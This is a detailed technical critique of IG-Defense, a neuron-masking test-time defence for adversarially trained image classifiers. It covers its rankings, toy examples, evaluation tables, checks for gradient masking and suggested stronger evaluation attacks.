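The shift has the same direction in all five networks, though its size varies more than threefold. On average, failed attacks lowered the true class's neurons more than successful ones did (last column), so a fall in these neurons doesn't show that an attack has worked. A rise in a rival class's neurons is more informative. Kulkarni and Weng summarise failed attacks as lowering the activations of all neurons, but this is true only of the average. In DAJAT and TRADES-AWP, the neurons of the other classes rose by 5.1% and 13.4%.

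Part of the pattern follows from how these networks work. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, note that ResNet-18 averages each channel of its penultimate layer over the image and feeds the averages into a single linear layer. If $\bar a_j(x)$ is the average for neuron $j$, each logit is

$$f(x)_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, \bar a_j(x) + b_c ,$$

with a weight $w_{cj}$ for every pair of class and neuron. An attack can change the answer only by changing these sums, so the neurons that contribute most to them are the likeliest to move. The architecture does not dictate that the other neurons should stay almost still.

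The CIFS paper also suggests that adversarial training only partly corrects the effect of attacks on channel activations. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, attacks mostly amplified channels with negative weights for the true class. Adversarial training reduced this effect, but about 150 of the 512 channels were still much more active on attacked images than on clean ones. CIFS suppresses such channels too, but builds the suppression into training.

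### Two ways to rank the neurons

Kulkarni and Weng offer two methods for making the neuron importance rankings, and each has to run only once per base model.

The first, leave-one-out ranking (LO-IR), follows the removal experiments in Network Dissection, but instead of accuracy it records the average fall in a class's logit over that class's training images:

$$\Delta_c^{[j]} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y):\,y=c}\big[f(x)_c - f^{[j]}(x)_c\big] ,$$

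where $f^{[j]}$ is the network without neuron $j$.

For the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18, the answer can be worked out without removing anything. Switching off neuron $j$ deletes one term from the sum for the logit, so

$$\Delta_c^{[j]} = w_{cj}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\bar a_j(x) \mid y = c\big] .$$

A neuron is important to a class if it is usually active on images of that class and has a large positive weight for it. One pass over the training data could compute this for all neurons. This measure doesn't work in earlier layers. Measuring importance by removing neurons one at a time can also mislead, because two neurons with the same function may each seem unnecessary.

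The second method, CD-IR, adapts *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), which describes neurons in words. Network Dissection needs images in which a person or another model has marked every concept pixel by pixel. CLIP-Dissect instead uses CLIP, a list of words, and a set of probing images that need no labels. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image, and the method records how strongly each neuron in the network under study responds to the same images. It then assigns each neuron the word that best fits the images to which the neuron responds most.

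Kulkarni and Weng replace the list of words with the names of the classes and use the training set as the probing images. They keep CLIP-Dissect's formula for the fit between neuron $j$ and class $c$:

$$s_c^{[j]} = \sum_i \log\Big(1 + \pi_{ij}\big(p(c \mid x_i) - 1\big)\Big) - \lambda \log p(c) .$$

Here $p(c \mid x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP gives to class $c$ for image $x_i$, and $\pi_{ij}$ is a weight for how clearly the image belongs among those that excite the neuron. In Oikarinen and Weng's settings, $\pi_{ij}$ falls from 0.998 for the top-ranked image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero for the rest. If CLIP gives the class a probability of 1, the image adds nothing to the sum. If the probability is 0, the image subtracts 6.2 when it ranks first and 3.5 when it ranks hundredth. An earlier version of the score gave each top image full weight, so a single image with a probability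 near zero could lower a label's score enough to rule it out.

The last term penalises words that fit every neuron in the layer. This helps when choosing a word for a neuron, but IG-Defense ranks neurons for a fixed class, so the term is the same for every neuron and does not affect the ranking. The ranking therefore depends only on how well each neuron's top 100 training images match the class name.

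The leave-one-out ranking measures a neuron's effect on the output, while the CLIP-Dissect ranking measures which inputs activate it. A neuron that responds strongly to cats but has little weight in the cat logit would rank high under CLIP-Dissect and low under leave-one-out.

On one graphics card, CD-IR ranked the 512 neurons of a ResNet-18's penultimate layer in about 2 minutes, while leave-one-out took about 28 minutes with eight parallel threads. Kulkarni and Weng consider CD-IR's rankings slightly worse, because masking with them lowers accuracy on clean images more, especially when there are many classes. The ranking only has to be done once, so it is worth spending 28 minutes to get a better one.

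### The two passes

The defence uses either ranking to build a table $M$ with a row for each neuron and a column for each class. Each column contains a 1 for the top $k$ neurons of that class and a 0 for the others.

When an image $x$ arrives, the first pass adds random Gaussian noise $v$ and turns the base model's logits into a soft pseudo-label, a list of weights $p$ with one weight per class:

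$$p_c = \frac{e^{f(x+v)_c/\tau}}{\sum_{c'} e^{f(x+v)_{c'}/\tau}} , \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0, (\epsilon/2)^2 I\big) .$$

This is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much of the total goes to the leading class. Kulkarni and Weng set it to 0.01. They use one noise sample per image, with a standard deviation of 4/255 for CIFAR-10.

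The second pass uses the image without noise. It multiplies the penultimate layer's activations $A(x)$ by the weighted mask $Mp$ and lets the rest of the network, $h$, finish the computation:

$$\hat y' = h\big((Mp) \cdot A(x)\big) .$$

With $\tau = 0.01$, the leading class gets almost all the weight, even when its lead is narrow. If "dog" leads "cat" by 0.2, a softmax with a temperature of 1 gives dog 55% and cat 45%, and the mask would blend the two classes' neurons. Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 raises the lead to 20, and cat's weight falls to about two in a billion. In practice, the second pass keeps the top $k$ neurons of a single class.

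Kulkarni and Weng use soft weights instead of picking the leading class. This lets gradients flow from the second pass back through the first, which is meant to prevent gradient masking. But dividing logits by 0.01 is the same as multiplying them by 100, and large logits made PGD's gradients vanish in a model that Croce and Hein examined. In the example above, a small change in the dog logit changes dog's weight by only about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ times the change in the logit, compared with 0.25 times at a temperature of 1. An attacker still gets useful gradients through $A(x)$, but they contain almost no information about how to change the choice of mask. Attacks computed on the base model don't have this problem, because they target the first pass directly.

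### A network with five neurons

Kulkarni and Weng illustrate the method with a classifier that has five neurons in the masked layer, two classes and $k = 2$. Assigning numerical values to the neurons in this example shows what masking can and can't do.

Suppose the logit for cat is the sum of neurons 1 and 2, and the logit for dog is the sum of neurons 4 and 5. Neuron 3 affects neither. The top two neurons are 1 and 2 for cat, and 4 and 5 for dog. A clean photograph of a cat produces the activations (3, 2, 1, 1, 0), which give logits of 5 for cat and 1 for dog. An attack changes the activations to (1.8, 1.4, 1, 2.2, 1.2). This lowers the activations of cat's top neurons and raises those of dog's, as in the five real networks, and dog now has the higher logit, 3.4 to 3.2.

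| Photograph of a cat | First pass (cat, dog) | Neurons kept | Second pass (cat, dog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5, 1 | 1 and 2 | 5, 0 |
| Attacked, no noise | 3.2, 3.4 | 4 and 5 | 0, 3.4 |
| Attacked, helpful noise | 3.2, 3.1 | 1 and 2 | 3.2, 0 |

In the second row, the mask removes all the evidence for cat, and dog's lead grows from 0.2 to 3.4. The defence has made the wrong prediction more confident, as the anti-adversary defence did. In the third row, the noise happens to lower neuron 4 from 2.2 to 1.9 during the first pass. Cat takes the lead, so the mask keeps cat's neurons. The second pass then gives the right answer, even though it uses the attacked activations without the noise.

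When classes have separate neurons, as here, the second pass always gives the same answer as the first. Kulkarni and Weng acknowledge that masking brings no improvement if the pseudo-label is wrong, and that without noise an attack computed on the base model would carry over to the defended one. They therefore added the noise.

A network masked for the wrong class loses most of what it needs to find the right one, and experiments by Bau and colleagues suggest that this problem isn't limited to toy networks. When they kept only the 20 neurons most important for recognizing ski resorts, the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes, but its accuracy over all 365 classes fell from 53.3% to 2.1%.

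The outcome can change if the classes share a neuron. Let neuron 2 count towards both classes, but twice as much towards cat:

$$f_{\text{cat}} = a_1 + 2a_2, \qquad f_{\text{dog}} = a_2 + a_4 + a_5 .$$

Suppose a typical dog photograph produces activations (0, 2, 1, 1, 3). Neurons 5, 2 and 4 then contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the dog logit, so the top two neurons for dog are 5 and 2. The top two for cat are still neurons 1 and 2, and the attacked cat image has the same activations as before.

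| Photograph | Activations | First pass (cat, dog) | Neurons kept | Second pass (cat, dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | (3, 2, 1, 1, 0) | 7, 3 | 1 and 2 | 7, 2 |
| Attacked cat | (1.8, 1.4, 1, 2.2, 1.2) | 4.6, 4.8 | 2 and 5 | 2.8, 2.6 |
| Typical dog | (0, 2, 1, 1, 3) | 4, 6 | 2 and 5 | 4, 5 |
| Unusual dog | (0, 2, 1, 2, 1.5) | 4, 5.5 | 2 and 5 | 4, 3.5 |

Now the mask corrects the attacked cat without help from noise. The attack relied heavily on neuron 4, which usually matters little for the dog class, so the mask removes it. The shared neuron 2 stays and favours cat. But the mask also removes neuron 4 for the genuine dog photograph in the last row, which relies on it, so the network classifies that photograph correctly on the first pass and wrongly on the second.

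An attacker who knows the ranking could avoid the correction by using neuron 5 more and neuron 4 less. With activations of (1.8, 1.4, 1, 1.9, 1.5), dog still wins the first pass, 4.8 to 4.6, and also wins the second, 2.9 to 2.8. It would take experiments to find out whether a real attacker can steer the activations this precisely within the perturbation limit.

For a linear last layer, and leaving aside the constants $b_c$, the second pass replaces the provisional class $c$ with another class $d$ only if

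$$\sum_{j \in S_c} \big(w_{dj} - w_{cj}\big)\, \bar a_j(x) > 0 ,$$

where $S_c$ is the set of neurons kept for $c$. Activations in these networks are normally zero or positive, so at least one of the kept neurons must count more towards $d$ than towards $c$. The ranking picks neurons that support $c$, but it doesn't check whether they support some other class even more.

How many neurons the classes share depends on the dataset. With $k = 50$, the lists for CIFAR-10's ten classes have 500 entries in total, and a ResNet-18 has 512 neurons, so the classes could in principle have separate sets. CIFAR-100's lists have 5,000 entries drawn from the same number of neurons, so the average neuron is on about ten lists. For ImageNet, Kulkarni and Weng keep 750 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons for each of 1,000 classes, so the average neuron is on about 366 lists. They suggest this overlap as a possible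 reason why CD-IR loses more clean accuracy on the larger datasets.

CIFS instead handles a wrong first answer by computing each channel's importance from several leading classes together, on the reasoning that the true class is often among them and that similar classes share useful features. In the first version of the toy network, such a mask would keep both cat and dog neurons, so it would no longer reinforce the mistake, but it wouldn't correct it either.

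### How many neurons to keep, and where

The number $k$ sets how far the second pass can depart from the base model. If $k$ equals the number of neurons in the layer, the mask is all ones and the second pass is the same as the base model. A smaller $k$ removes more of the attack's influence but also more of the evidence for the right answer.

Kulkarni and Weng varied $k$ from 10 to 500 on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Robustness improved more at lower values, but they warn that going below 10 may reduce clean accuracy. They report that clean accuracy holds up to $k = 100$ with the CLIP-Dissect ranking and up to at least 400 with leave-one-out. An upper limit is surprising, because keeping more neurons should eventually restore the network's original clean accuracy. They attribute the difference between the two methods to the quality of the rankings.

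Changing $k$ doesn't require a new ranking. Measuring robust accuracy takes about six hours for each value of $k$, so Kulkarni and Weng suggest searching with clean accuracy, which takes about two minutes. Their rule of thumb is that robustness usually improves when clean accuracy stays close to the base model's. This assumes that a mask that is harmless on clean images also helps on attacked ones, but a mask that keeps every neuron matches the base model's clean accuracy without improving robustness.

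They also tried masking each of the ResNet-18's four main stages while keeping 50 neurons. Masking the early stages greatly reduced clean accuracy, and robust accuracy fell with it. The first stage of a standard ResNet-18 has only 64 channels, so keeping 50 removes 14 of them, or 22%. In the last stage, the same setting removes 462 of 512, or 90%, but reduces accuracy much less. Early channels detect edges, colours and textures that nearly every class needs, while late ones are more specific to particular classes. Kulkarni and Weng therefore mask the penultimate layer in their other experiments.

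### How far neuron labels depend on the probing images

Both rankings describe how neurons behave on a particular set of images, and other images may produce different rankings. There is more evidence on this problem for neuron-labelling methods than for IG-Defense's rankings. That evidence applies most directly to the CLIP-Dissect version, which labels neurons with class names.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues ran Network Dissection on one scene classifier with two collections of labelled photographs. The two runs gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 neurons. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table detector with one collection and a horse detector with the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the images in one collection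 and 0.5% in the other, and the method can't find that a neuron responds to dogs if it tests the neuron on hardly any images of them.

CLIP-Dissect's accuracy also depends on the choice of probing images. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron's correct label is the name of its class. It labelled 95.0% of them correctly with ImageNet photographs, 70.5% with the Broden collection used in early versions of Network Dissection, and 46.2% with CIFAR-100. Neurons inside a network are harder to describe. In a separate check of 500 randomly chosen neurons, Oikarinen and Weng judged 65.5% of the descriptions to be a good match.

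IG-Defense largely avoids this problem by probing each network with its own training images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe images that resemble the training data. A defender who downloads a base model without its training data would have to find substitute images, which could make the ranking less reliable.

Small changes to the probing images can also change neurons' labels. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise to the images and counted how many neurons in a scene classifier's last convolutional layer changed labels. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 6% changed under Network Dissection and 28.7% under MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions. At 0.05, where the images still looked the same, about 18% and 42% changed.

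Deliberate changes did far more damage. Srivastava and colleagues used PGD to alter the probing images, lowering a neuron's activation where an image showed its current concept and raising it where the image showed another. They changed fewer than 10% of the images, by at most 4/255, and 96% of the neurons in that layer received new Network Dissection labels. In 49% of cases they could choose the new label. They changed one neuron's label from bus to bed by altering 2,532 of 63,296 images by up to 3/255.

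Later layers were generally easier to corrupt than early ones, which is a concern for a defence that masks the penultimate layer. But Srivastava and colleagues didn't test CLIP-Dissect, and altering a photograph at test time can't change a ranking that the defender computed beforehand. To corrupt the ranking, an attacker would have to tamper with the images used to compute it, which in IG-Defense are the training data. Leave-one-out doesn't use concept labels, but it averages activations over the same images, so tampering could affect it too.

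The score is another source of error. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) later compared 18 ways of scoring neuron labels in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, and report that only five pass two simple checks. One check randomly deletes half of a concept's labels and the other adds extra ones, and the score should fall in both cases. Mutual-information scores of the kind CLIP-Dissect uses are not among the five.

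Their example is a neuron that responds to pets. A score based only on the images that excite the neuron most is perfect for "pet" but also for "animal", because all of those images show animals. CD-IR has a similar weakness because it uses only 100 images per neuron. A neuron that responds only to white kittens would score very well for "cat" but wouldn't help recognize most cats.

The number of images also matters, particularly for rare classes. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on how far a score measured on $n$ probing images can stray from its true value. If the score is the AUC, and a share $\rho$ of the images show the concept, the error is at most

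$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The limit for plain accuracy is the same without the factor $\rho(1-\rho)$. For a class that makes up a tenth of the images, as in CIFAR-10, the limit for AUC is therefore 3.3 times as large as the one for accuracy. For a class that makes up a thousandth, roughly as in ImageNet, it is about 32 times as large. The formula doesn't cover CLIP-Dissect's own score, but it shows why a probing set that is ample for ten classes may be thin for a thousand.

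As a practical check, the same paper proposes drawing many random samples from the probing images, repeating the labelling on each and seeing which labels recur. A defender could test a neuron ranking the same way, by counting how often each neuron stays in a class's top $k$. In a simpler test, Kulkarni and Weng found that either ranking still improved robustness when they computed it from only 10% of the probing data.

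## What the IG-Defense evaluation shows

Kulkarni and Weng added IG-Defense to eleven base models and reported higher robust accuracy for all of them. Under AutoAttack, the average gains given in the paper's abstract are 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 4.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on ImageNet. Against a broader set of nine attacks, the average gains are smaller, between 0.6 and 1.8 points. The paper's ablation, which tests the defence with parts removed, suggests that a better attack would reduce the gains further.

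All eleven base models had already gone through adversarial training. In the table, names such as NuAT refer to the training method. WideResNet-34-10 is larger than ResNet-18 and has 640 neurons in the masked layer instead of 512.

| Dataset | Test images | Budget | Neurons kept per class | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 8/255 | 50 | NuAT, OAAT, DAJAT (ResNet-18); NuAT, TRADES-AWP, DAJAT (WideResNet-34-10) |
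| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 8/255 | 50 | OAAT, DAJAT (ResNet-18); LAS (WideResNet-34-10) |
| ImageNet | 5,000 | 4/255 | 750 | FAT, RTB (ResNet-50) |

### The nine attacks

Three attacks target the complete defence, including its noise and mask: AutoAttack with standard settings, the label-only attack RayS with 10,000 queries per image, and APGD with EoT, which averages gradients over 20 runs.

The other six are transfer attacks, computed on the base model and then tried on the defended one. Four are versions of APGD, using cross-entropy loss, the Carlini-Wagner loss, a targeted form of Croce and Hein's logit-ratio loss, and EoT. As the 2022 checklist recommends, these four give the defended model the highest-loss image even when the attack failed on the base model. The last two are AutoAttack and RayS again.

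An image counts towards worst-case robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all nine attacks. The table gives the results for the TRADES-AWP base model, with the CLIP-Dissect ranking (CD-IR) and the leave-one-out ranking (LO-IR).

| Attack | Computed on | No defence | CD-IR | LO-IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Defended model | 56.17% | 60.26% | 59.61% |
| RayS | Defended model | 61.68% | 83.84% | 85.03% |
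| APGD with EoT | Defended model | 56.42% | 61.41% | 60.47% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | Base model | 58.83% | 59.73% | 59.07% |
| APGD, Carlini-Wagner loss | Base model | 56.76% | 58.02% | 57.32% |
| APGD, targeted | Base model | 56.25% | 57.53% | 57.58% |
| AutoAttack | Base model | 56.17% | 59.43% | 59.02% |
| RayS | Base model | 61.68% | 72.74% | 72.98% |
| APGD with EoT | Base model | 56.42% | 59.60% | 59.17% |
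| Reported worst case | | 56.12% | 57.46% | 57.88% |

The last figure in the table must be wrong. Worst-case accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under any single attack, but 57.88% is higher than the 57.32% and 57.58% that LO-IR scored under two of the transfer attacks. Unless those two figures are wrong, the true worst case is at most 57.32%, which makes the gain at most 1.20 points instead of the reported 1.76. The paper gives the same breakdown for two other base models and three competing defences, and those figures are consistent.

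Transfer attacks determine nearly all of the result. With CD-IR, targeted APGD alone lowers accuracy to 57.53%, and the other eight attacks together cause only seven more images to be misclassified.

RayS has almost no effect on the defended model. It lowered the accuracy of the OAAT ResNet-18 with CD-IR from 79.85% to 79.80%, a difference of five images in 10,000, but reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 56.74%. RayS works by checking which side of a decision boundary an image is on, and the defence's noise probably makes those checks unreliable.

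### From headline gains to worst-case gains

The paper's headline gains come from the LO-IR ranking. The table shows the average gain in points for both rankings, calculated from the paper's results for each base model.

| Dataset | AutoAttack, CD-IR | AutoAttack, LO-IR | Worst case, CD-IR | Worst case, LO-IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
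| ImageNet | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.85 |

On CIFAR-10, the average worst-case gain ranges from 1.1 points (ResNet-18 with CD-IR) to 1.7 (WideResNet with LO-IR). The overall LO-IR average is 1.5 points, but correcting the TRADES-AWP figure lowers it to at most 1.4. The abstract reports an average improvement of 1.5 points under adaptive attacks, which matches the uncorrected LO-IR average but not the ImageNet results. The CIFAR-100 average depends heavily on OAAT, which gained 3.00 points, while the other two models gained 1.51 and 0.90.

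Some of these gains amount to only a few dozen images. With LO-IR, the FAT model's worst-case accuracy on ImageNet rose from 26.24% to 27.08%, a gain of 42 images out of 5,000. Under AutoAttack alone, the gain seemed to be 145 images, but other attacks in the set made the model misclassify 103 of them.

Whether the net gain of 42 images could be chance depends on how many images only one of the two models gets right under attack, which the paper doesn't report. Let $b$ be the number that only the defended model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the base model gets right. The net gain is $b-c$, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{b+c}$. If the defence causes no new errors, then $b = 42$ and $c = 0$, and the gain is about 6.5 standard errors. If it corrects 192 errors and causes 150, the gain is only about 2.3 standard errors.

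All 22 combinations of base model and ranking show a worst-case gain, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But a systematic weakness in the attacks could also produce gains this consistent.

Kulkarni and Weng describe the losses in clean accuracy as much smaller than the worst-case gains. This is true of most of the CIFAR-10 results, where the losses average 0.1 to 0.3 points. On ImageNet, however, CD-IR lost an average of 1.47 points of clean accuracy, with a worst-case gain of 0.62 points. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the LAS model's clean accuracy from 64.89% to 62.13%, with a worst-case gain of 0.70 points. The paper's text gives CD-IR's average loss on CIFAR-100 as 0.43 points, but the losses for the three models in its results table average 1.23 points. LO-IR left clean accuracy almost unchanged on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

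### Hedge Defense, SODEF and the anti-adversary defence

Kulkarni and Weng ran the same nine attacks on three of the defences that Croce and colleagues had re-evaluated in 2022. The table shows the change in worst-case robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points.

| Defence | OAAT, ResNet-18 | DAJAT, ResNet-18 | TRADES-AWP, WideResNet | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | −0.33 | +0.10 | −0.40 | 46× |
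| SODEF | −0.34 | +0.50 | −0.07 | 2× |
| Anti-adversary | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 8× |
| IG-Defense, CD-IR | +1.34 | +0.91 | +1.34 | 2× |
| IG-Defense, LO-IR | +1.29 | +0.89 | +1.76 reported, at most +1.20 | 2× |

Of the defences compared, only IG-Defense improves all three base models. According to the paper, it is four times faster than the anti-adversary defence, its strongest rival. SODEF is as fast as IG-Defense but, unlike IG-Defense, needs training.

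The comparison also shows that AutoAttack can be misleading when it targets a test-time defence directly. By that measure, the anti-adversary defence adds 18 to 23 points to these base models, far more than IG-Defense, but it adds nothing in the worst case.

The set of attacks may favour IG-Defense. It extends tests that Croce and colleagues used to break the three older defences, so it covers those defences' weaknesses well. The transfer attacks target IG-Defense's dependence on its first prediction, but none of the six attacks accounts for the noise that Kulkarni and Weng added to stop such transfers.

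### What the ablation supports

The ablation uses the TRADES-AWP model on CIFAR-10. For the random masks, Kulkarni and Weng assigned each class an arbitrary set of 50 neurons.

| Passes | Mask | Noise in first pass | Clean | AutoAttack on the model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No | 85.36% | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| 1 | None | Yes | 84.93% | 56.19% | 56.14% |
| 2 | None | No | 85.35% | 56.15% | 56.12% |
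| 2 | Random | No | 85.23% | 56.14% | 56.12% |
| 2 | Random | Yes | 85.33% | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| 2 | CD-IR | No | 85.09% | 59.00% | 56.12% |
| 2 | CD-IR | Yes | 84.98% | 60.26% | 57.46% |
| 2 | LO-IR | No | 85.33% | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| 2 | LO-IR | Yes | 85.17% | 59.61% | 57.88% (at most 57.32%) |

Noise alone adds 0.02 points in the worst case, or two images. Random masks of the same size with noise add 0.03 points. Ranked masks with noise add 1.34 points with CD-IR and a reported 1.76 with LO-IR. The gain therefore depends on the choice of neurons.

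Without noise, however, masks from both rankings leave worst-case accuracy at 56.12%, the same as the base model's. This is a problem for the reasoning behind IG-Defense, because if masking by itself limited the shift in activations, it should protect at least some images even without noise.

The ablation also undermines the headline gains. Without noise, running AutoAttack directly on the CD-IR model gives a robust accuracy of 59.00%, but transfer attacks show that the true figure is at most 56.12%. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 2.88% of the images, and a transfer attack that never used the mask found them. Adding noise raises the AutoAttack figure only to 60.26%. About 70% of the headline gain on this model was thus already present in the version without noise, which has no worst-case gain. The proportion is the same for LO-IR.

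Random masks do not mislead AutoAttack in this way. They also hardly affect clean accuracy, even though they keep only 50 of the 640 neurons, so information about each class must be spread widely across the layer. The ranked masks instead keep the neurons that most favour the class predicted in the first pass. This probably increases that class's lead over the others in the second pass, which makes a correct prediction harder to change with gradients.

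### The checks for gradient masking

Kulkarni and Weng checked for gradient masking in several ways and concluded that there was none. Most of the checks can rule out severe masking, but they could miss an error of one or two points.

The IG-Defense paper reports that running two passes without a mask gave the same robust accuracy as the base model, and takes this as evidence that two passes don't hide gradients. But without a mask, the first pass has no effect on the second, so this check can't detect a problem with the way the first guess selects the neurons.

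The IG-Defense evaluation also compared AutoAttack with the black-box Square Attack. On the DAJAT ResNet-18, CD-IR had 54.81% accuracy under AutoAttack and 61.76% under Square Attack. The gradient-based attacks were therefore more effective, as they should be when gradients are useful. SODEF failed this check because its accuracy was lower under Square Attack (59.54%) than under AutoAttack (64.11%).

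A stronger version of AutoAttack doubled APGD's steps to 200 and used more random restarts.

| Defence on the DAJAT ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | Stronger AutoAttack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.50% | 52.45% | 52.45% |
| CD-IR | 54.81% | 53.87% | 53.36% |
| LO-IR | 54.53% | 53.93% | 53.34% |
| SODEF | 64.11% | 55.09% | 52.95% |
| Anti-adversary | 75.51% | 74.61% | 52.45% |

Kulkarni and Weng call the reductions for IG-Defense marginal. They are small compared with total accuracy but not with the gain, which fell from 2.31 to 1.42 points for CD-IR and from 2.03 to 1.48 for LO-IR. The base model lost only 0.05 points, so the standard attack was already closer to its limit on the base model than on the defended model. The anti-adversary defence also lost less than a point, even though its accuracy under AutoAttack is overstated by more than 20 points. A small drop in this test is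 therefore weak evidence that the gradients are sound.

Kulkarni and Weng also plotted the loss as they moved an image in the gradient direction and in one direction at right angles to it. The surface was smooth and had no higher peak away from the gradient, but the plot covers only a two-dimensional slice of a 3,072-dimensional space. They then increased the number of APGD steps from 1 to 200. More steps made the attack stronger, and its success levelled off much as it did on the base model.

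Finally, they raised the perturbation limit. At 32/255, AutoAttack reduced the DAJAT base model's accuracy to 0.52% and the defended versions' to 0.71% and 0.72%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks in voting, applied the same check and found a ResNet-20 that kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack at 255/255. That limit allows any change to the image, so the remaining accuracy is a clear sign of masking. IG-Defense shows no such sign, but accuracy can fall almost to zero at 32/255 and still be overstated by two points at 8/255.

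### How noise and masking could produce the gain

Kulkarni and Weng report that the best transfer attack on their defence beats direct AutoAttack in all six detailed comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.7 points. An attacker with full access to the defence also has access to the base model inside it, so a good direct attack should do at least as well as a transfer attack. Kulkarni and Weng sensibly include transfer attacks in the worst-case result, but this doesn't fix the direct attacks. Images on which only a working direct attack would succeed still count as robust.

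The likely cause is the low temperature in the first pass, which leaves direct attacks with almost no gradient for changing the choice of mask. Averaging over 20 noise samples won't help much if most of the gradients are close to zero. At this temperature, the soft mask is nearly as flat as a hard mask, which weakens Kulkarni and Weng's argument that it already does the job of BPDA's smooth approximation.

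This suggests how the ablation results could arise without masking adding any real robustness. Transfer attacks often leave an image just past the base model's decision boundary, and noise can move some of these images back. Noise alone doesn't improve the worst-case result, because AutoAttack can target the noisy network directly and reaches 56.19%. In the full defence, the ranked mask carries the noisy guess into the second pass and also weakens direct attacks. The images that noise moved back are then classified correctly under every attack in the set. Random masks don't favour the guessed class, so they don't produce the gain.

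The ablation figures support this explanation. IG-Defense's first pass is the same model as the noise-only version, which has a worst-case accuracy of 56.14%. The attacks therefore found an image that fools the noisy first pass in 43.86% of cases. In the tests without noise, fooling the first pass completely cancelled the mask's benefit. If the same is true with noise, the perturbations that fooled the noise-only model should also reduce IG-Defense's accuracy to about 56.1%, leaving almost no gain over noise alone.

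The calculation is approximate because each run draws new noise. A perturbation that fooled the noise-only model on one draw might fail on the next, and some of the 43.86% may be such borderline cases. The second pass also uses the image without noise, so it could sometimes give a different answer. Still, the paper doesn't report this test, which is the most direct attack on the defence's known weak point.

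The paper's results with different noise settings fit the same explanation. Robust accuracy rose as the noise increased from 1/255 to 16/255, while clean accuracy fell. The gain persisted when the first pass averaged up to 16 noise samples, so it doesn't depend on a single random draw. But these tests used transfer attacks computed without noise, so they don't show whether the gain would hold against an attack that accounted for the noise.

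In normal use, IG-Defense draws noise once per image. If the model misclassifies an image on 20% of draws, it will usually get that image right in a single test, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Taking the worst case over nine attacks captures some of this effect, since each attack is a separate test. The tables give one figure per test and don't show how much it varies between runs.

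### Tests by other researchers

IG-Defense was published in 2024, and no independent re-evaluation with adaptive attacks seems to have appeared as of December 2026. The one outside test, in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), uses an attack that was not designed for IG-Defense. The attack uses CLIP to make a single perturbation that pushes many different images towards a chosen class. It needs no access to the target model or its training data, and its default perturbation limit is 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

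The IG-Defense evaluation reports results before and after adding the defence. The table compares these with the evaluation's results for 13 robust CIFAR-10 models that use adversarial training and no test-time defence.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attacker's class chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before IG-Defense | 93.0% | 1.2% | 97.9% |
| After IG-Defense | 85.5% | 60.2% | 23.1% |
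| Robust models without IG-Defense | 83.5% to 95.5% | 55.7% to 63.5% | 14.7% to 30.4% |

Much or all of the very large apparent improvement may come from a change of base model. The figures after adding IG-Defense are within the range for adversarially trained models alone. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 76.2% to 52.3%, whereas IG-Defense lowered it by at most 1.6 points in its original tests on that dataset. The 76.2% is typical of an ordinary ResNet-50, and the 52.3% is close to the 54.30% that Kulkarni and Weng measured for the adversarially trained FAT model with CD-IR. Xu and colleagues don't give results for the same adversarially trained network with and without the mask.

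Their attack is also much weaker than a white-box one. At a limit of 32/255, it left IG-Defense with 60.2% accuracy, while AutoAttack had left the DAJAT version with less than 1%.

### Experiments that would settle the question

The most informative experiment would attack the noisy first pass and then try the results on the complete defence. For each image, the attacker would look for the perturbation that maximises the average loss over many draws of the noise $v$:

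$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_v\big[ L\big(f(x+\delta+v),\, y\big) \big] .$$

This attack avoids the mask and the low temperature. It should target confident mistakes, so that a new noise sample is unlikely to undo them. If worst-case accuracy on the TRADES-AWP model stayed near 57.5%, the evidence for a real gain would be much stronger. A result near 56.1% would mean the gain came from the choice of attacks.

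A direct attack could compute gradients at a temperature of 1 and check for success at 0.01. The gradients would then indicate how to change the mask, while the defence being tested would stay the same. The attack could also add the losses of the two passes, so that it keeps making progress when one of them gives no useful gradient.

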